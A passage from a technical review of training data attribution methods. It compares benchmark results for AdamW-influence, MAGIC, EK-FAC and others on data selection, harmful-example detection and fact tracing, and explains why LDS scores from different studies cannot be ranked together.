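| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 28 | 0.64 | 103 | 0.63 | 170 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 1,265 | not feasible | – | not feasible | – |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 846 | 0.28 | 28,026 | not feasible | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 17 | 0.43 | 447 | 0.40 | 3,444 |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.70 | 15 | 0.42 | 50 | 0.30 | 126 |
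| TrackStar | 0.52 | 34 | 0.33 | 289 | 0.37 | 368 |

The sampled version of AdamW-influence keeps up to 8,192 random gradient entries per layer and averages the scores from ten such samples. It was the most accurate feasible method on both larger models, and it took less than three minutes. But the training lasted only 16 updates at a low learning rate, which favors this method because its errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining updates. The one-processor limit also ruled out MAGIC on models it might handle with several processors or with LoRA.

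### DATE-LM: practical tasks and simple baselines

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution helps in practice with selecting training data, finding harmful examples and tracing facts. It included simpler methods that don't try to estimate influence. Representation similarity compares a model's internal vectors, gradient similarity compares the directions of its gradients, and LESS does the same after adjusting the gradients for the Adam optimizer.

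The table shows some of their results, which come from Llama-3-8B for data selection and Llama-3.2-1B for the other tasks. The harmful-example scores measure how well a ranking puts fewer than 100 harmful examples ahead of about 10,000 harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In the harder version, the harmless data includes refusals of harmful requests. The last column is the share of relevant training examples in the top 50.

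| Method | MMLU accuracy after selection | Harmful examples | Harmful examples, with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5% | – | – | 0.24 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LESS | 60.0% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| EK-FAC | – | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | – | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |

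For data selection, gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection and gave a worse model. However, the models from the three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9%, so most of the differences in that column could be noise. WildGuard was the best at finding harmful examples. Adding refusals hardly affected its accuracy, but made the attribution methods much less accurate because they confused harmful responses with safe responses to similar requests.

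Attribution did best on facts, where Jiao and colleagues report that it consistently beat the simpler methods. They replaced names in the training evidence, for example "Microsoft" with "Google", to make word matching less useful. But on Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity and representation similarity found 62.6% and 62.5% of the relevant examples, while LESS found only 49.1%. Their test is a content test, like CATT and the Copenhagen study.

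### How far methods agree

If two methods rank training examples similarly, a user can choose the faster one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets. The methods use gradients, a model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Each comparison covered 1,000 random training documents.

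Methods that use different kinds of information agreed weakly, and the choice of model made little difference. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that use the same kind of information. Among the other pairs, only combinations of word-matching and embedding methods exceeded 65%. They therefore recommend using two methods of the same kind when filtering documents with a fast method before applying a slower one.

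They also report that plain gradient similarity and a curvature-adjusted version had almost no correlation over all documents but agreed well on pairs. They interpret this as agreement on relative importance without agreement on the full ranking. That interpretation is doubtful, because the share c of random pairs that two rankings put in the same order determines their overall correlation. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is 2c − 1.

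A more likely explanation is that their pairwise test could reverse a ranking. It fitted a separate predictor for each query, and a negative coefficient would turn consistent disagreement into high accuracy. An accuracy of 75% can therefore mean a correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5, and the two could cancel in the average. A fast method that reverses the ranking for some queries would be a poor substitute unless the user knew which queries those were.

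### Why LDS figures from different papers can't be ranked together

A method's LDS depends on what share of the data researchers remove, and MAGIC's falls as that share grows. ContextCite's tests remove about half of the sentences, so comparing its LDS with that of a training data method tested on removals of 1% can't establish which is more accurate.

Training settings affect a method's score even when the same share of the training data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and removed 1% of the data, as did Chen and colleagues, but MAGIC scored 0.96 in one study and 0.91 in the other.

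Randomness in training affects both the highest possible score and what the methods must predict. A perfect method scores 1 with a fixed seed, but only about 0.77 on Vary and colleagues' typical CIFAR-10 classifier with five random seeds per subset. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed, so they tested how well TRAK and EK-FAC predict one specific model, although these methods estimate average behavior over training runs. MAGIC did better in that test, but the result doesn't show how the methods would compare at predicting the average.

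An average LDS also depends on how many of the queries are hard to predict, and ContextCite's correlations varied widely even within one dataset.

Two tests of Bergson's own implementations show how much the figures can change. Both used GPT-2 trained on WikiText, but one removed random subsets of the data and the other single sequences.

| Method | Random subsets (LDS) | Single sequences (rank correlation) |
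|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 |

SOURCE and EK-FAC differ by only 0.13 in one test and 0.09 in the other, but comparing SOURCE's figure from the second test with EK-FAC's from the first would make SOURCE look three times as accurate. The four methods rank in the same order in both tests, which is better evidence of their relative accuracy than any single figure.
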